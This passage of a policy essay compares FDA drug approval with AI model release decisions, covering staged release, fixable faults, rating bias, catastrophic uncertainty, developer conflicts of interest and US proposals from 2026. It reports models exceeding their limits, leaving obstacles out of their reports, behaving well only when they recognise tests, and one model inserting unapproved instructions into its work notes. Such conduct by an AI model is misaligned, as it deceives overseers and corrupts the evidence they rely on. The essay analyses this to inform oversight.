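The number needed to harm does not reflect this difference. Suppose a million people use a product, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. About 100 of them will be harmed, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single fault harms all of them. The expected number harmed is still 100 and the number needed to harm is still 10,000, but the number of people harmed will be either zero or a million. Most real faults fall between these extremes.

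A staged release limits the harm from faults that appear quickly. If the update fails when only 1% of those million people have it, it can harm at most 10,000. A staged release does little against bad advice whose consequences appear after the developer has given everyone the update.

A model may also harm people who never used it. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organisations that buy an AI system from the people they use it on, who often have less power. When a company uses a model to screen job applicants, the applicants have not agreed to the risk of its errors.

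The FDA has experience weighing a product's effects on people who don't use it. It considers the risk that an opioid painkiller poses to others in the patient's household. Vaccines also affect people who never receive them, mostly for the better. The oral polio vaccine that American children took until 2000 contained a weakened live virus that could spread to other people, which protected some of them and, very rarely, paralysed one. A committee deciding whether to release an AI model can likewise count harms to people who don't use it, although it may struggle to identify those people.

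Refusing to release a model also protects the public less than refusing to approve a drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug stays on the shelf, where it is unlikely to hurt anyone, while someone could steal a model's parameters. The model's developer may also run it internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in an internal OpenAI evaluation of an unreleased model.

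Shared exposure is a modest problem for flattery and misreported work, since the harms are mostly separate and a developer can count them. It is a serious problem for agents that can act on other people's computers, because an average rate of harm is a poor measure of the worst case and a decision made at release may come too late.

### Faults that engineers can repair

Natalizumab works by keeping white blood cells out of inflamed tissue, and the same action probably lets the JC virus cause disease in the brain. Biogen cannot remove the side effect and keep the drug. An AI developer, however, can often retrain a flattering model and keep most of its new abilities. The developer therefore has to show both that the gains outweigh the flattery and that waiting for a repair would be worse than releasing the model now.

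The developer could reply that it can release the flawed version now and replace it when the repaired one is ready. If the flawed version does any net good, users gain in the meantime. But a company may work less urgently on a fault once the product is selling well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that for some group of users the flawed version is worth a net 4 extra tasks a week and a repaired version would be worth 26. The repair takes two weeks, and the company will use the model for 24 weeks after that. If it holds the model back, there is a 90% chance that it completes the repair. If it releases first, the chance is 60%. In either case, users get the flawed version if the repair fails. The expected totals are

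$$\text{wait: } 24 \times (0.9 \times 26 + 0.1 \times 4) \approx 571,$$

$$\text{release first: } 2 \times 4 + 24 \times (0.6 \times 26 + 0.4 \times 4) \approx 421.$$

Releasing first gains 8 tasks in the first two weeks but loses about 158 later. It would be the better choice only if it lowered the chance of a repair by less than about 1.5 percentage points. A developer could try to keep the reduction that small by publicly committing to withdraw the flawed version on a set date.

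Faults in AI models are not always easy to fix. The persistence that let GPT-6.1 Astra finish more tasks may also have led it to exceed its limits, and retraining can introduce a new fault. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Drug companies, meanwhile, can sometimes reduce a side effect by changing the dose or the interval between doses. AI models and drugs therefore differ only in degree in how easily their faults can be fixed, but the difference is large enough that the FDA's usual question, whether the benefits outweigh the risks, is too lenient for many faults in AI models.

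### Products that distort the evidence about themselves

In the second trial of the obesity implant, heartburn was much more common with the working device than with the sham, so some patients may have guessed that their device was real. Researchers call this a failure of blinding, and it matters because people who expect a treatment to work may report better results or try harder. They may also feel better partly because they expect to, which is a placebo effect.

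Ratings of a flattering model have a different problem. In simplified form, a user's rating of an answer is

$$R = Q + E + F,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the answer, $E$ is the effect of the user's expectations, and $F$ is the effect of flattery on the user's judgment. When a developer compares a new version with an old one, the difference in ratings is

$$\Delta R = \Delta Q + \Delta E + \Delta F.$$

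If users don't know which version they have, their expectations should be about the same in both groups, so $\Delta E$ is close to zero. But blinding doesn't remove $\Delta F$, because the flattery is in the answer. Suppose quality falls by 0.1 points and flattery adds 0.3 points to the rating. Blinded users will rate the new version 0.2 points higher, and a larger experiment will make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that quality has improved.

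The closest medical parallel to a flattering AI model is a drug that lifts patients' mood, so that people with arthritis report less pain while their joints deteriorate. Investigators can detect this by X-raying the joints. Similarly, AI developers can ask experts to judge a model's advice, or compare its account of its work with a record of the commands it ran. These checks cost more than counting thumbs-up ratings, but they largely solve the problem.

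An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes it harder to assess than a pill, which can't detect that the patient is in a trial. Carpenter and Ezell cite concerns that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Suppose a model misreports 5% of its work in ordinary use but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 20% of tests. Its measured rate will be 4%. If an update raises misreporting in ordinary use to 8% but the model now recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 3.2%. The developer would announce an improvement even though the model had become considerably less honest.

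Models can also affect the records that developers rely on. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, during training, an unreleased model had sometimes inserted unapproved instructions into notes summarising its work. In one case it wrote that it had been "freed" and did not need to be subservient. OpenAI described this behaviour as extremely rare.

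The difference from medicine that weakens the evidence most is that a model may behave well only in tests, which would mislead even the experts who grade its answers. The developer therefore needs evidence from real use, in logs that the model cannot alter. Until it has some, it should treat a good honesty score as weak evidence if the model often recognises tests.

### Harms without probabilities

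Carpenter and Ezell's most fundamental objection concerns the numbers used to weigh benefits against risks. They argue that the list of things that could go wrong with a drug is usually manageable. Reviewers know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver and how to detect the damage, and trials and later monitoring are large enough to estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death.

Catastrophic AI risks may differ from the risks of medicines in several ways. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Some AI risks may be like that, and others may be worse because nobody has thought of the event yet. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. Testers are limited too, because they look for failures they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial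 crisis, regulators' stress tests of US mortgage institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

An example shows what this does to a benefit-risk calculation. Suppose an update completes 28 million extra tasks in a year, and that some catastrophe would be as bad as a trillion failed tasks. The update does net good if it raises the probability of that catastrophe by less than

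$$\frac{28{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000028,$$

or about 1 in 36,000. If informed people's estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is anywhere between 100,000 and 1 billion failed tasks. The range is so wide that the calculation cannot settle anything, and further tests of the usual kind may not narrow it.

Carpenter and Ezell write that a tester's ability to imagine the end of the world is not a good enough reason for the most restrictive response, and that anyone who considers such a scenario should also consider how people would react to it. They don't claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible.

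Their main proposal is to start with lighter rules and learn from them. The FDA's powers grew this way. A 1906 law let the federal government act only against drugs already on sale. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved and particular crises prompted it to act. For AI, they see registration and the reporting of test results and incidents as ways to find out which harms occur and how to measure them.

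Carpenter and Ezell also suggest ways to improve testing. Researchers could study a model's internal workings as well as its answers, test it in realistic but contained settings, and agree on standard methods so that results from different developers are comparable. Regulators might detect unreported models by the enormous computing power needed to train them. Countries could try different rules, and Carpenter and Ezell worry that making the rules uniform too early would reduce what everyone learns.

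One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that the most severe harms might occur before the lessons are learned. Reporting duties also need enforcement. Companies had committed to run 85 studies after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

This objection defeats a benefit-risk calculation for catastrophic risks, where limits set in advance make more sense. It is much weaker for sycophancy or misreported work, because a developer can define those behaviours, observe them thousands of times and estimate their rates. The rarest consequences, such as someone stopping a necessary medicine, are harder to estimate, but developers can at least identify them in advance.

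### Who makes the judgment

The FDA gains no revenue when it approves a drug, but the company that decides whether to release an AI model also sells it. This difference weakens the template more than any other, because the same benefit-risk table can justify opposite decisions depending on who fills it in.

In the worked assessment, an update that might do a net good of 18 units or a net harm of 42 was worth releasing to everyone only with at least 70% confidence that it was good. That calculation includes all of the harm, but most of the harm may fall on users and strangers. If the company bears only a fifth of the harm and counts only that share, the harm enters the calculation as 8.4, and the required confidence falls to $8.4/(8.4+18) = 32\%$. This can happen without anyone falsifying a test, because the people choosing the weights may notice lost sales more than other people's losses.

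The FDA's power to refuse approval also changes how companies behave before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency's standard is likely to be higher than their own. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since their future profits depend on whether it approves their next drugs. An AI company's release committee has no such power over the rest of the company unless the board grants it.

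The FDA depends partly on the companies it regulates, which run the trials it relies on and pay fees that fund its reviews. The AI Now Institute says the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies, and that this weakens the agency and may give the companies leverage. But FDA officials do not receive bonuses that depend on sales of the drugs they review.

Outside experts could provide some of the missing independence, but there are few of them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers capable of evaluating the leading models work for the companies that build them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models before release, depends on developers for access and receives computing credits from them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell count more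 than 60,000 bank examiners in US agencies.

### Calls for an "FDA for AI"

Some critics would solve this problem by taking the decision away from developers. Before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like system for large-scale deployment, "balancing risks and benefit". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, made a similar call on a podcast in autumn 2026, saying that companies have to do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA that a drug is safe, and that this seemed "the very least we should have for AI". Libnanews' *AI* reports that in November he proposed an international authority to which companies would submit evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms.

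Opponents mostly object to the delay. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the beta-blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for harmful drugs but not for deaths while a good drug waits. In the example above, an official who gave the harm of wrongly refusing the update only a fifth of its weight would require $42/(42+3.6) = 92\%$ confidence instead of 70%. The objection is fair, and making officials independent of the seller does not remove this bias. But approving a drug too readily can also kill people, as it did with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide.

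The essay also misleadingly contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model stays current. The years include discovering the drug and running the trials, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of such regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. A year-long review would be pointless for a model with a useful life of 10 to 15 months, but a 30-day review would take up about 7 to 10% of that time, and users would have the previous version in the meantime.

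The other common objection is that only large companies could afford the process. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is critical of the idea, reports that Marcus also warned that a few big companies could capture the regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, had earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

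### US proposals in late 2026

The Trump administration briefly considered something like Hinton's proposal. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government might let companies release advanced models only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". But a planned executive order turned out to be voluntary, and Trump postponed even that in May because it "could have been a blocker" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

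President Trump signed a version of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that developers can choose whether to show their models to the government before release. In July, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints about the secrecy of the new rules. This secrecy is another difference from the FDA, which publishes its reviewers' reasons.

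On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for each board committee to first meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

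The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or leave major risks out of the audit. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is less independent than an FDA reviewer, and the accord's auditor would check whether the controls work, not whether a release was wise. Some states have gone further. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating auditors.

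Several proposals in Congress would give the government more power. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) would review models before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft bill by the developer Anthropic.

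| Measure | Who examines the model | Power to stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None | Signed |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | None | Auditors due by December 31 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | In House committees since November |
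| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | Federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

Their prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

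Most of these measures concern disasters. Anthropic's draft would let a judge halt a model only over a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Marcus and Hinton asked for benefits to be weighed against harms, but none of the measures in the table, as these accounts describe them, requires that. Under the American AI Security Act, a substantial modification to a model would trigger a new review, in which the NSA's reviewers would ask whether the new version could help someone attack a power grid. The developer would still decide how many false reports to programmers were acceptable.
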